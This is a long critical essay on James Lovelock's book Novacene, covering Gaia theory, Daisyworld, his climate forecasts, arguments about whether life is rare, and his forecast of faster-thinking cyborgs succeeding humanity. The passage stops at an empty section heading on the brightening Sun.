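# James Lovelock's Novacene and superintelligent successors to humanity

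## Gaia, climate forecasts and electronic life before Novacene

*Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* is a short book that the English scientist James Lovelock (1919–2022) published with the journalist Bryan Appleyard in 2019, the year he turned 100. Lovelock expected artificial intelligence to give rise to beings that design and build themselves, think thousands of times faster than people do and replace them as the most intelligent life on Earth. He called these beings cyborgs, although they would consist wholly of engineered materials rather than a mixture of flesh and machine. The Novacene is his name for their age, which follows the Anthropocene, the age of human power over the planet. Lovelock thought that cyborgs would protect organic life, because they too would need a cool planet and living things to keep it cool. Many other writers who expect superintelligent machines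 fear that the machines will destroy humanity.

Much of the argument in *Novacene* rests on the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock proposed in the early 1970s. It holds that life and its physical surroundings form a single self-regulating system that keeps Earth habitable. The rest is forecast, and *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review in the London Review of Books, criticizes the book for having no citations. Readers therefore have to judge how well the evidence supports the hypothesis and how good a forecaster Lovelock was.

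### The detector and the air of Mars

Lovelock studied chemistry at Manchester and then joined the National Institute for Medical Research in London, where his work ranged from studying the common cold to freezing and reviving hamsters. In 1957 he invented the electron capture detector, an instrument that finds minute traces of a chemical in air. As the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in the London Review of Books, radiation frees electrons in a gas, molecules of certain substances capture them, and the number captured shows how much of the substance is present. Many pesticides and industrial pollutants capture electrons in this way. According to Appleyard in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Lovelock illustrated the detector's sensitivity by saying that if someone waved a chemical-soaked towel in Japan, it would pick up the traces in England a week later.

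He resigned from the institute in 1961 and worked for himself from then on. Projects for NASA paid for a laboratory, and Hewlett-Packard kept him on retainer for 32 years, according to Mossman's (2019) interview for the *New Statesman*. He also built gadgets for British intelligence.

Lovelock used the detector to find chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, in the air over Ireland. In 1971–72 he took the instrument to the Antarctic on the research ship *Shackleton* and found CFCs there too. Because the Southern Ocean had almost no sources of CFCs, the gases had to be spreading through the whole atmosphere and staying in it. The original data survive in James Lovelock's notebook from the RRS Shackleton voyage, at the Science Museum Group.

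NASA had meanwhile asked him to help with instruments for exploring the Moon and Mars. Lovelock argued that scientists could find out whether Mars had life without landing there. Living things take in some gases and give off others, so a planet with life should have an atmosphere far from chemical equilibrium, meaning that its gases would react with each other and disappear if nothing renewed them. Earth's air contains oxygen together with methane, which burns in oxygen. The air of Mars is nearly all carbon dioxide and has almost nothing left to react. Lovelock concluded that Mars was lifeless, and the Viking landers that searched there in the 1970s did not find life. Astronomers now apply the same reasoning, which an obituary in Scientific American calls the Lovelock test, to planets around other stars.

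In his biography of Lovelock, the basis for Mother Jones' *The Secret Affair That Bloomed Gaia Theory*, Jonathan Watts credits an early collaborator, Dian Hitchcock, with a far larger part in the early development of Gaia theory than anyone had acknowledged.

### Two versions of Gaia

If life keeps Earth's air so far from equilibrium, we still need to explain why the air has stayed fit for life. This is harder to explain because the Sun has grown hotter. By Lovelock's figures, its output has risen by 20% over 3.5 billion years, enough to have brought Earth's surface to 50 °C and set off a runaway greenhouse, in which warming adds water vapour to the air and the vapour causes more warming until the oceans evaporate. That did not happen, and Lovelock's explanation was that life had prevented it. His neighbour, the novelist William Golding, suggested naming the idea Gaia, after the Greek earth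 goddess. Lovelock developed it with the American biologist Lynn Margulis, and they published it together in 1974.

The Gaia hypothesis has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, life has a large influence on the air, the oceans and the temperature. Hardly anyone disputes this now. Earth system science, the study of how air, water, rock and living things affect one another, starts from it, and Lovelock deserves a good part of the credit. The biologist Ford Doolittle attacked the hypothesis in print in 1981 and still calls the original "remarkably naive". But he told Mossman that people before Lovelock tended to see the planet as all physics, and that Lovelock's correction was deep and very simple.

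In the strong form, the planet regulates itself so that conditions stay favourable to life. The weak form does not imply this, because organisms can change a planet enormously and for the worse. Conditions on Earth have also varied more than the strong form would suggest. Godfrey-Smith points out that the seas largely froze over at least once, and that oxygen probably rose to between 27% and 35% of the air in the Carboniferous period before dropping to about 15% in the Triassic, compared with 21% today. Life survived all of this, but that could be due to either self-regulation or luck. Biologists also objected that natural selection gives a planet no way to acquire goals.

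### Daisyworld

Lovelock answered the biologists with a computer model. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) recall that it was meant to show that regulation of a whole planet can emerge automatically, without foresight by any organism. Watson and Lovelock (1983) set it out in a few equations in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*.

Daisyworld is a cloudless planet whose sun slowly brightens. Two species of daisy grow on it. Ground under black daisies reflects 25% of the sunlight, bare ground 50% and ground under white daisies 75%; the reflected fraction is the albedo. The planet settles at the temperature $T_e$ at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

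$$\sigma (T_e + 273)^4 = SL(1 - A)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a physical constant, $L$ is the sun's brightness, $SL$ is the strength of the sunlight, and $A$ is the average albedo of the surface. More white daisies mean a higher $A$ and a colder planet.

A patch of ground that is darker than average is also warmer than average. In simplified form, the local temperature of a patch with albedo $A_i$ is

$$T_i = T_e + 20\,(A - A_i)$$

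The growth rate $\beta$ of a daisy depends on that local temperature and on nothing else:

$$\beta = 1 - 0.003265\,(22.5 - T_i)^2$$

The growth rate $\beta$ of both species peaks at 22.5 °C and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. Black daisies do well on a cold planet only because they warm themselves, and white ones do well on a hot planet because they stay cooler than the ground. Each species spreads in proportion to $x\beta - \gamma$, where $x$ is the share of the ground still free and $\gamma$ is the death rate, 0.3 in the published runs.

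When both populations are steady, growth balances death for each species, so $x\beta = \gamma$ for both, and both must have the same $\beta$. Black daisies are always warmer than white ones, so the two can grow equally fast only if their temperatures are equally far above and below the temperature at which growth peaks. The gap between them is 20 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 10 degrees, so the black daisies sit at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. As long as both species survive, those temperatures stay the same however bright the sun gets. Together the daisies always cover about two thirds of the planet, and only the proportions of black and white change.

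Solving the equations with these values shows that a bare planet would warm from roughly 5 °C to 50 °C as $L$ rises from about 0.74 to about 1.36. With both daisies present, the planet instead cools from about 26 °C to about 19 °C. Watson and Lovelock also prove algebraically the odd result that this planet gets colder as its sun gets hotter. The plants regulate the temperature only because they grow better at some temperatures than at others and alter the temperature by growing; the model contains no target temperature.

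Watson and Lovelock then tried to make Daisyworld's temperature regulation fail. They let white clouds form over the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still held the temperature fairly steady. The regulation depends on the peak in the growth curve. Whichever way life pushes the temperature, it eventually reaches a range where more life means slower growth, and the push weakens.

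The daisies can regulate the temperature only until the sun reaches a certain brightness. Beyond that, the last daisies die and the temperature jumps to that of bare ground. In the runs with white daisies alone, the sun had to dim well below the level that had killed them before they could return. Lovelock's later climate warnings also describe a system that regulates itself until it suddenly fails.

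Daisyworld refutes the claim that planetary regulation needs planning or cooperation, but it is not evidence that Earth works this way. Watson and Lovelock called the step from the model to Earth "rather tenuous", though they did sketch a possible mechanism. If living things remove carbon dioxide from the air, and cold reduces the amount of life, then a cold spell lets carbon dioxide build up and the planet warms again. Watson later moved away from Lovelock's view that a living planet regulates its climate as a matter of course. He suggested that complex life may have been unable to evolve on a planet without a stable climate, in which case observers would find themselves on a stable planet whether or not life had made it so.

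### The forecasting record

Lovelock was warning about climate change when few others were. According to Mossman, he told a group of Shell executives in 1965 that it would be their biggest problem by 2000. (Watts dates a warning to Shell to 1966.)

He made a worse forecast about his own discovery. Reporting the *Shackleton* measurements in *Nature* in 1973, he wrote that the CFCs constituted "no conceivable hazard". The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes this and his later recognition that it was wrong. CFCs react with almost nothing, so he thought they were safe. A year later, Molina and Rowland's *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* showed that they were dangerous because they were so unreactive. The gases can last 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Lovelock afterwards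 said he had meant only that they were not toxic. Rowland had taken up the problem after hearing of Lovelock's results, so the *Shackleton* data led to the correction of Lovelock's forecast.

The forecasts that made Lovelock notorious began in January 2006 with a newspaper article, *The Earth is about to catch a morbid fever* (Lovelock, 2006). He predicted that temperatures would rise by 8 °C in temperate regions and 5 °C in the tropics during the century. He also predicted that billions of people would die before 2100 and that "the few breeding pairs of people that survive" would live in the Arctic. His book *The Revenge of Gaia* came out the next month. In *My 2006 'Climate Book of the Year'*, published in 2025, the climate researcher Mike Hulme quotes the book's probable scenario, in which the climate settles into a new state six to eight degrees hotter once carbon dioxide passes 500 parts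 per million. The carbon dioxide level in 2025 was about 425 parts per million.

In 2008 the *Daily Mail* reported Lovelock's view that floods, drought and famine would reduce the world's population by 2040. He also estimated that 80% of humanity would die by 2100. His 2009 book, *The Vanishing Face of Gaia*, presented a model in which the temperature suddenly jumps by 9 degrees. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* thought the approach would need much more scientific support before anyone accepted it.

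In April 2012, Lovelock took back much of his climate forecasts. He told the American news site MSNBC that scientists had thought 20 years earlier that they understood the climate, and that this had led to "some alarmist books – mine included" (*James Lovelock's climate change U-turn*, The Conversation). The climate scientist Michael Mann was unsurprised. He told Live Science that Lovelock had been at the alarmist end of scientific opinion and was mostly coming back to the mainstream (*'Gaia' Scientist Takes Back Climate Change Predictions*).

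Lovelock gave a poor reason for coming back, which was that the world had barely warmed since 2000 and that twelve years was a reasonable time to judge by. Payne (2012), in *Climate change*, an article for the website Carbon Brief, explained that twelve years is too short because surface temperatures vary from decade to decade. Every period longer than 22 years since 1945 shows warming, and more than 90% of the extra heat since 1955 has gone into the oceans, which kept warming. Lovelock's own 2009 model had already implied that the climate would cool briefly before the great jump, and that a few cold summers would therefore prove nothing.

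By 2014 Lovelock could better explain why his forecasts had been too dire. *The Revenge of Gaia* "was over the top", he said in a *Nature* interview that appears in Scientific American as *"Gaia Hypothesis" Originator James Lovelock Reflects on His Career*. He had seen how closely carbon dioxide and temperature matched in ancient ice and projected future temperatures in a straight line, forgetting how much heat the oceans store and how much they slow change. He now expected the coming century to be nowhere near as bad as the worst case. He still saw no hope of a political solution and recommended a "sustainable retreat", in which countries protect their own food supply and living conditions instead of trying to stop the warming. His new book that year had the same calm tone. The writer Matt Ridley, a long-standing opponent of climate alarm, was delighted, and his *James Lovelock recants his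 alarmism* quotes Lovelock's admission that he had "tended to exaggerate the immediacy of global warming".

With *Novacene* Lovelock changed his mind again. He told Mossman that he had been wrong not to worry more about the climate, though his worry now had a different basis than in 2006. Gaia was old, he said, and a shock such as an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might kill it, as a car crash might kill a man of 100. The Sun will keep brightening whatever people do about carbon dioxide, so in Lovelock's view, as Appleyard reports it, there is no choice in the long run but to cool the planet.

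Lovelock was good at noticing what mattered but bad at predicting its scale and timing. CFCs did build up in the atmosphere and the climate did warm, but he was guessing when he said that CFCs were harmless and when he predicted how many people warming would kill. He stated these guesses as confidently as his measurements. Readers of *Novacene* have to trust the same kind of judgement, which is the kind he most often got wrong. He could also be careless with facts. Godfrey-Smith points out that in 2014 Lovelock repeated the false story that a ban on the insecticide DDT caused a huge rise in malaria deaths. To his credit, he retracted claims in public, and said that this is easier for someone with no employer.

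### Electronic life in 2014

Lovelock anticipated the cyborgs in his calmer 2014 book, *A Rough Ride to the Future*. He begins its story in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine. The engine burned coal to pump water out of flooded mines, so miners could reach more coal to fuel more engines. Lovelock treated this as an event in the planet's chemistry as well as in human history, because people had unknowingly become the catalyst for a reaction between buried carbon and the oxygen in the air.

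Lovelock called what followed accelerated evolution. Penguin's summary of *A Rough Ride to the Future* puts the change at roughly a million times the speed of Darwinian evolution. The number is hard to take literally, because Darwinian evolution works through inherited differences in survival and reproduction, while engineers choose their designs and copy them at will, and the two have no common unit of measurement. But it is reasonable enough as a loose way of saying that technology now alters the planet much faster than new species do.

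In the book, Lovelock also suggests that humans could become the intelligent part of Gaia, and he compares their effect on the planet to that of the first photosynthesising organisms, which remade the atmosphere some 3.4 billion years ago. He had made a similar point even in his darkest period, calling humans "the nervous system of the planet" in the 2006 article and saying that Gaia had seen herself from space through them. In 2014 he added that this nervous system might not stay human. He imagined that people would "merge with our electronic creations" and that life might pass from wet carbon chemistry to silicon. The combined biological and electronic brains would then guide Gaia's next step, "with or without us as the lead species".

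By 2019 Lovelock had dropped the idea of a merger between humans and electronic life. The cyborgs of *Novacene* are a separate form of life that descends from human inventions and has no human body parts. In 2014 he had also supposed that electronic life could tolerate a hotter Earth, a view he had reversed by 2019.

### How the book came about

The original text of *Novacene* was 55,000 words long and so odd that the publisher did not know what to make of it and passed it to Appleyard. He had known Lovelock since 1988, when he briefly wondered whether Lovelock was deranged, and the manuscript made him wonder again. Over three months he shortened, clarified and reorganised it and, in his words, "added some poetry". The order of the argument and some of its more striking phrases may therefore be Appleyard's. Lovelock's interviews from the same period are a useful check on what he himself believed.

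In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Powell asked Lovelock what had inspired the dramatic vision in *Novacene*. Lovelock said he had written the book partly to support his family, since "money doesn't grow on trees". He had also been thinking of the planet as a self-regulating entity and wondered where that would lead.

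## Humans as the cosmos's knowers and cyborgs as their successors

Lovelock (2019) opens *Novacene* with the cosmos, far from his earlier thinking about a self-regulating planet. The book's 23 short chapters are divided into three parts, "The Knowing Cosmos", "The Age of Fire", which covers the Anthropocene, and "Into the Novacene", which covers the cyborgs. In the first part, he argues that humans are the only beings anywhere who understand the universe. This explains why he cares so much about what comes after humans, since their extinction would end that understanding unless some successor carried it on.

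### The case for being alone

Lovelock first argues from how long evolution took. In a passage that Appleyard quotes, he says it needed 3.7 billion years to get from the first primitive life to an organism that understands things, "almost a third of the age of the cosmos". (The cosmos is 13.8 billion years old, so it is closer to a quarter.) If it had taken a billion years longer, he argues, the brightening Sun would have ended life before anyone could do anything about it. "Our existence is a freakish one-off," he concludes. In BBC Science Focus' interview *James Lovelock*, he also cites strokes of luck, such as the collision that probably formed the Moon, and says that the cosmos is too young for such a chain of events to have happened twice.

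This does not follow, because evolution can happen on billions of planets at once. The age of the cosmos limits how long each planet has had, but the number that succeed depends on the odds on each planet, which Lovelock does not estimate. The science writer Tom Chivers, reviewing the book for UnHerd, complained that Lovelock calls it "clear" that life evolved only once when this is "a huge and ongoing fight".

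The physicist Brandon Carter had made a better argument from time in 1983. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains this argument and challenges it. Humans appeared after about 5 billion years on a planet whose star will last about 10 billion. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so he thought it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared when Earth was young. If it is much longer, most planets run out of time, and on the few where intelligence appears, it tends to appear late. Humans appeared fairly late, so Carter concluded that intelligence is rare.

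He called the improbable stages along the way hard steps. With $n$ of them, the chance of completing them all within a time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$. On the rare planets where they all happen within the available time $T$, the last one therefore comes on average at

$$\bar{t} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,T$$

Intelligent life would be expected to appear halfway through a planet's habitable period if its evolution required one hard step, two thirds of the way through if it required two, and five sixths if it required five. Carter concluded that there were one or two such steps. Later models suggest the biosphere will last only another 1 to 1.9 billion years, which would mean humans appeared 70–80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. That timing fits a larger number of steps.

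The most popular candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which makes them look improbable. Mills and colleagues suggest that rival versions may instead have died out without trace, or that the first success may have left no room for a second. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned captured bacteria into photosynthetic organs only 90 to 140 million years ago, something biologists long thought only the ancestors of plants had done. Just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

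Oxygen could explain why humans came so late. For about the first half of Earth's history, the air held no more than traces of oxygen. People need at least 53–59% of the present level, which the air has reliably contained for only about the last 9% of that history. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they allow that the rise of oxygen may itself have been a rare piece of luck.

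Lovelock cannot easily reject this explanation, because living things produced the oxygen. Carter treated Earth as a fixed environment in which life evolved, whereas Lovelock spent half his life arguing that organisms change their environment. If they do, they may also make it suitable for intelligence, so his own theory gives a reason to doubt that humans are a freak accident.

The early start of life on Earth does not settle the question either. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the end of the heaviest meteorite bombardment, which might suggest that it starts easily. But if the later steps are slow, observers will exist only on planets where life started early, as *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) points out. Carter held that people can learn nothing about the odds from the existence of life on Earth, since they would find life on their own planet either way.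 *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) presents a reply by Whitmire, who asks how probable life on Earth was before it began. On that reasoning, its existence is evidence that life starts easily, but only weak evidence because it is a single case.

### Where is everybody?

Lovelock's other argument is that no aliens have turned up. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book in Nautilus, he recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where are they?" over lunch in 1950. The galaxy is old enough for a spacefaring species to have crossed it long ago. Lovelock adds that any earlier civilisation like ours would have built artificial intelligence, which would by now be everywhere and easy for astronomers to see.

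Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show why an empty galaxy need not be surprising. In their example, nine things must go right for a star to have a civilisation, and the chance of each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and practically no chance of being empty. But several of the nine chances might be close to zero, which would make their product tiny. When they drew the nine numbers at random many times, the galaxy came out empty 21% of the time.

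They then did the same with their estimates of the real uncertainties, the largest of which is how often life begins. They put the chance that humans are alone in the galaxy at 52% before accounting for the lack of evidence of aliens, and between 53% and 99.6% afterwards. For the observable universe, the chance afterwards was between 39% and 85%. Sandberg and colleagues say that these numbers reflect how little we know. It is reasonable to think that humans may well be alone, but the estimates are too uncertain to call this clear.

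The high figures come from assuming that civilisations spread through the galaxy, since a lack of radio signals shows very little. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled the chance that Earth would have picked up a signal in its roughly 65 years of listening. Even with plenty of habitable planets, the median chance was below 42%, and it fell below 6% if life elsewhere takes as long to reach the space age as it did here. So Lovelock has to assume that hyperintelligent machines spread. Yet he told BBC Science Focus that his cyborgs would want to keep things on Earth as they are "for a fair time", because nowhere else in the Solar System would suit them better. If alien cyborgs also tend to stay at home, the fact that we have not seen any is weak evidence that they do not exist.

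Whether humans are the cosmos's only knowers affects how much would be lost if they died out and left no successors. Lovelock's forecast that cyborgs are coming does not depend on humans being alone.

### Logic and intuition

Lovelock also has unusual views on understanding. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, his most impassioned argument is that language is a curse, because it forces people to think in chains of cause and effect at the expense of intuition. He writes that self-regulating systems "wholly defy a logical explanation that uses step-by-step arguments". Daisyworld is a counterexample, because its equations, which Lovelock helped to write, explain step by step how a planet can regulate its own temperature.

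Lovelock's example from history is also weak. Nineteenth-century astronomers explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, and Lovelock blames their mistake on cause-and-effect logic. Chivers replies that Einstein found the right explanation with mathematics. Lovelock says most of his inventions came to him by intuition, and there is no reason to doubt it, but so did his mistaken guess that CFCs were harmless.

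### Three ways of using sunlight

In the second part, Lovelock asks readers to stop thinking of the Anthropocene as "a great crime against nature". He calls it "a product of evolution", the second of three stages in life's use of the Sun. Meehan Crist describes the stages in a review for the London Review of Books. In the first, photosynthesis, organisms used sunlight to split water and stored the energy in chemicals. Their waste product, oxygen, was harmful to the life of the time, but life recovered and flourished. In the second, which began with Newcomen's engine, people burned coal, which stores energy that plants captured from sunlight long ago. They turned the heat into mechanical work, with carbon dioxide as the waste product. In the third, cyborgs will convert sunlight into information.

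Crist objects that a history told like this "leaves no room for justice". A small share of humanity burned most of the fossil fuels, but Lovelock makes the burning look like a natural event for which no one is responsible. Crist is right that calling it a product of evolution does not excuse it, since everything people do is a product of evolution in his sense, including crimes.

The third stage also fits the sequence less well than the other two. A leaf turns light into chemical energy and an engine turns heat into work, but a computer does not turn energy into information, because all the electricity it uses to arrange information comes out again as heat. The energy also doesn't have to come from the Sun. Lovelock himself wanted nuclear power to drive the development of AI, and the energy in uranium does not come from sunlight.

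A claim about physics underlies the third stage. A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two possibilities such as 0 and 1. Lovelock calls the bit "the fundamental particle from which the universe is formed", and he thinks the prime objective of the cosmos is to convert all matter and radiation into information. The physicist John Wheeler had proposed something similar in 1989. Under the slogan "it from bit", he argued that every physical thing gets its significance from the answers to yes-or-no questions. Tallis, in *An Itsy-Bitsy Universe*, finds Wheeler's version absurd.

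Crist borrows her objection from the Gaia scholar Bruce Clarke, who says that Lovelock treats information as a substance on a par with matter and energy. A bit is always a bit of something, such as a switch that could be on or off. Lovelock's claim that the universe consists of bits is also hard to reconcile with his claim that it is being converted into information, since there would be nothing left to convert. Perhaps he means only that intelligent beings turn events into knowledge, which is true but gives no reason to think that the cosmos has an objective. He was more careful when speaking to BBC Science Focus, describing the bit's special status as just "one idea". Asked whether being the source of this intelligence would give humans a sense of meaning, he called such thoughts "sheer hubris".

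The claim about bits still matters to the book because it lets Lovelock regard machines as the heirs of living things. If the important thing about life is that it handles information, silicon can take over from cells with no important loss. Gaian Systems' *Lynn Margulis, Autopoietic Gaia, and the Novacene* objects that Lovelock has abandoned the living constituents of Gaia. His old collaborator Margulis insisted that Gaia is autopoietic, meaning it continually produces itself.

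### From AlphaZero to cyborgs

The third part opens with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional go player in October 2015. AlphaGo learned partly from human play, but AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned only by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it was better than any human at chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess). In the extract in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), Lovelock takes this as a sign that the Novacene has already begun, and sees in AlphaZero "something close to absolute autonomy from its human makers".

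AlphaZero was much less autonomous than that. DeepMind's engineers gave it the rules, the aim of winning and its learning method. It worked out how to play well, but it played no part in designing itself. Lovelock thinks that devices already design themselves "to a significant extent", on the grounds that no craftsman could make a phone's processor by hand, but this shows only that engineers now need computers to design computers.

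Lovelock's cyborgs would go much further. He defines a cyborg as an organism "as self-sufficient as one of us" but made of engineered materials, and it could be as small as a microbe or as large as an elephant. He credits the word to Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined it in 1960. They were thinking of astronauts with devices added to their bodies, which is closer to the usual meaning, part flesh and part machine, than to Lovelock's. In the review essay *Novacene*, Krzanowski (2021) points out that Lovelock's cyborgs are also "self-replicating and self-improving".

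Lovelock says that cyborgs will arise from Darwinian evolution, and also that "intentional selection" will replace natural selection. These claims are compatible if we separate how new designs arise from how some of them become common. In nature, new variants arise by blind mutation, whereas cyborgs would invent theirs on purpose and correct errors as soon as they found them. But some cyborgs would still leave more copies than others, and their designs would spread. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the organism with the most progeny succeeds, and that this rule holds in every realm of life. "So there are things that will be changed deliberately," he said, "but it's still evolution." Darwin might have accepted this, since he introduced natural selection through the example of pigeon breeders, who choose their birds deliberately.

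This kind of evolution needs a population of competing cyborgs that copy themselves. If one machine or a handful of companies decided what to build, that would be engineering, and selection would have little effect. Where selection does operate, it favours whatever gets copied most, so it favours beings that understand the cosmos only if understanding helps them to multiply.

Lovelock is more convincing when he argues that electronic life needs organic life to create it, because its components do not occur in nature. Earth has no natural source of ultrafine wires of pure, unbroken metal, for instance, and he sees no way for such things to assemble themselves from the chemicals common on planets. Organic life can start from simple chemistry, and after a few billion years it may produce a species that can make these components. He adds that electronic life evolves so fast that it would have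 filled the universe by now if it could start unaided. This second argument again assumes that machines spread, but the first is sufficient without that assumption. However, the first argument concerns only how electronic life begins, so electronic life might still outlast the organic life that created it.

### Ten thousand times faster

Lovelock expects cyborgs to think about 10,000 times faster than people. He told BBC Science Focus that signals travel about 10,000 times more slowly along neurons than along copper wire. The actual ratio is about two million even for the fastest human nerve fibres, which carry signals at about 100 metres a second, compared with roughly 200 million metres a second in a copper cable. In the book he says that cyborgs could in theory think a million times faster than people but puts the practical figure at 10,000, without showing how he gets from one to the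 other.

He and Appleyard then mix the two up. These are the consequences of each:

| | 10,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do a human year's thinking | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Time to do 12,000 years' thinking | 1.2 years | 4.4 days |
| How long a 24-hour journey would feel | 27 years | 2,700 years |

Lovelock says that a flight to Australia would feel like about 3,000 years to a cyborg at 10,000 times human speed, but that figure is right for a million times human speed. Appleyard writes that cyborgs could digest all human thought since the first settlements, 12,000 years' worth, "in minutes", which is too fast even at a million times human speed, though reading the results would be quicker than thinking the thoughts again. Lovelock also says that a cyborg could respond to light in a femtosecond where a single cell needs a second. He calls this a million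 million times faster, but the ratio is a thousand times larger.

The larger difficulty is that the speed of thought depends on more than signal speed. It also depends on how long each switch takes to change state, how many operations run at the same time, how far data must travel to and from memory, and how many steps must wait for earlier ones. The brain's parts are slow, but billions of them work at once.

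Speed does not determine the quality of thinking either, as Lovelock's own example shows. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the best conventional program of the time, examined 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. AlphaZero still won because it was better at choosing which positions to examine. Lovelock therefore needs an argument about how cyborgs think to get from beings that think 10,000 times faster to beings "thousands then millions of times more intelligent", and he does not have one. The physical world would also limit how much fast thinkers could gain from their speed. Lovelock admits that cyborgs could move no faster than people do, and an experiment that takes a year would still take them a year.

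### AI that improves AI

Lovelock nevertheless expects change to be so fast that the whole Novacene will last only about a century, Appleyard reports. He bases this on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He writes that, as a result, big steps will take a few years, then a few months and finally a few seconds. Crist points out that the doubling has shown signs of slowing. Even if it continued forever, the time between doublings would stay at two years rather than shrink.

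The steps get shorter only if the machines speed up the work of improving machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design and each generation designs the next in half the time. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … years, which never exceeds four however many generations there are. Chivers, who rejects most of the book, agrees with Lovelock that improvements make further improvements easier and that AI could go through enormous revolutions in hours. But any part of the work that does not speed up limits the acceleration. If building factories or waiting for results takes up a tenth of the first step and never gets faster, no later step can be shorter than that tenth.

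Machines already help to improve machines, since engineers use AI programs to write software and design chips. But people still make the chips, build the data centres and supply the electricity, so today's models are not yet cyborgs by Lovelock's definition.

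## Whether cyborgs would keep the Earth cool and need humans to do it

Writers who worry about superintelligence usually ask how people could control it or give it good values. Lovelock thinks its self-interest will be enough. In a passage that Mind Matters' *Pioneer Environmentalist* (2022) quotes, he writes that humans and machines will not go to war "because we need each other", and that "Gaia will keep the peace". His argument has five steps:

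1. The Sun is getting brighter, so Earth will overheat unless something cools it.
2. Above an average of about 47 °C, an ocean planet becomes unlivable even for beings made of silicon.
3. Cyborgs will stay on Earth.
4. Organic life keeps Earth cool.
5. Cyborgs will therefore preserve organic life, including humans.

The Sun is certainly getting brighter. Everything after that is open to doubt, starting with the temperature limit.

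### The 47 °C limit

In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, Lovelock says he noticed the figure of 47 °C on weather charts in the hot summer of 2018. He calls this temperature just about liveable for humans. He also recalls that in the 1940s he and a colleague had to find out how much heat destroys skin. They were supposed to burn anaesthetised rabbits, but Lovelock found this repellent, so they burned themselves. A copper rod burned them in one second at 60 °C and in a minute at 50 °C, but cooler rods did not burn them in five minutes.

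These are facts about human bodies, but computer chips routinely run hotter than 47 °C. The weather charts also showed temperatures in particular places on particular days, while the global average is about 15 °C.

Lovelock applies the limit to cyborgs because of water. Water vapour absorbs the infrared radiation by which Earth loses heat. Unlike carbon dioxide, it condenses when the air is cold, so the amount of vapour follows the temperature and amplifies any warming. Lovelock thinks this feedback would get out of control if the sea surface reached the 40s Celsius. At an average of 47 °C, Earth would irreversibly start to become like Venus. The ocean might turn into supercritical steam, a state between liquid and gas that dissolves rock, and silicon beings could not survive that either.

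The feedback is real, but it differs from a runaway greenhouse. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, call confusing the two a common misconception (Watson is Lovelock's co-author on Daisyworld). A warmer surface normally sends more radiation to space, which stops the warming. Water vapour weakens this effect, but eliminates it only when the air holds so much vapour that radiation from the surface cannot get out. The radiation that escapes then comes from high in the atmosphere, where the temperature no longer depends on the surface, so it cannot rise above about 300 watts per square metre. A planet that absorbs more sunlight than that keeps warming until its surface passes 1,100 °C and glows at wavelengths that vapour lets through, but Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre.

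A runaway greenhouse therefore depends on how much sunlight a planet absorbs, not on a particular surface temperature. Carbon dioxide warms the surface without adding sunlight, so Goldblatt and Watson think it is unlikely to start one, though they do not rule it out. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), Leconte, Forget and colleagues used a three-dimensional climate model and got a runaway with about 10% more sunlight than today. That is enough because a warmer Earth has less ice and more water vapour, so it absorbs a larger share of the light. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) discusses another model, in which Earth avoids a runaway until the Sun is 21% brighter.

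Earth could still become extremely hot without a runaway greenhouse effect. Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean and found no stable climate with an average temperature between about 25 °C and 61 °C. Once the planet warmed past the lower temperature, changes in its clouds heated it to the higher one. The warming stopped there, but so much water vapour was then high in the atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its water to space. About 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide was enough to cause this, and halving the level did not reverse it. The real Earth would need more, because the simulated planet started about 6 °C warmer than Earth.

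Lovelock also suggests, more tentatively, that an average of about 30 °C might be a tipping point. That guess fits this simulation much better than his 47 °C does. The simulated planet passes through 47 °C as it warms, but nothing special happens there.

He is also wrong that 47 °C is the limit for "any kind of life" on an ocean planet. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) describes a plant from Death Valley, *Tidestromia oblongifolia*, that photosynthesises fastest at 47 °C. One grass can survive weeks of daily exposure to soil at 65 °C with the help of a fungus.

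### How soon the Sun becomes a problem

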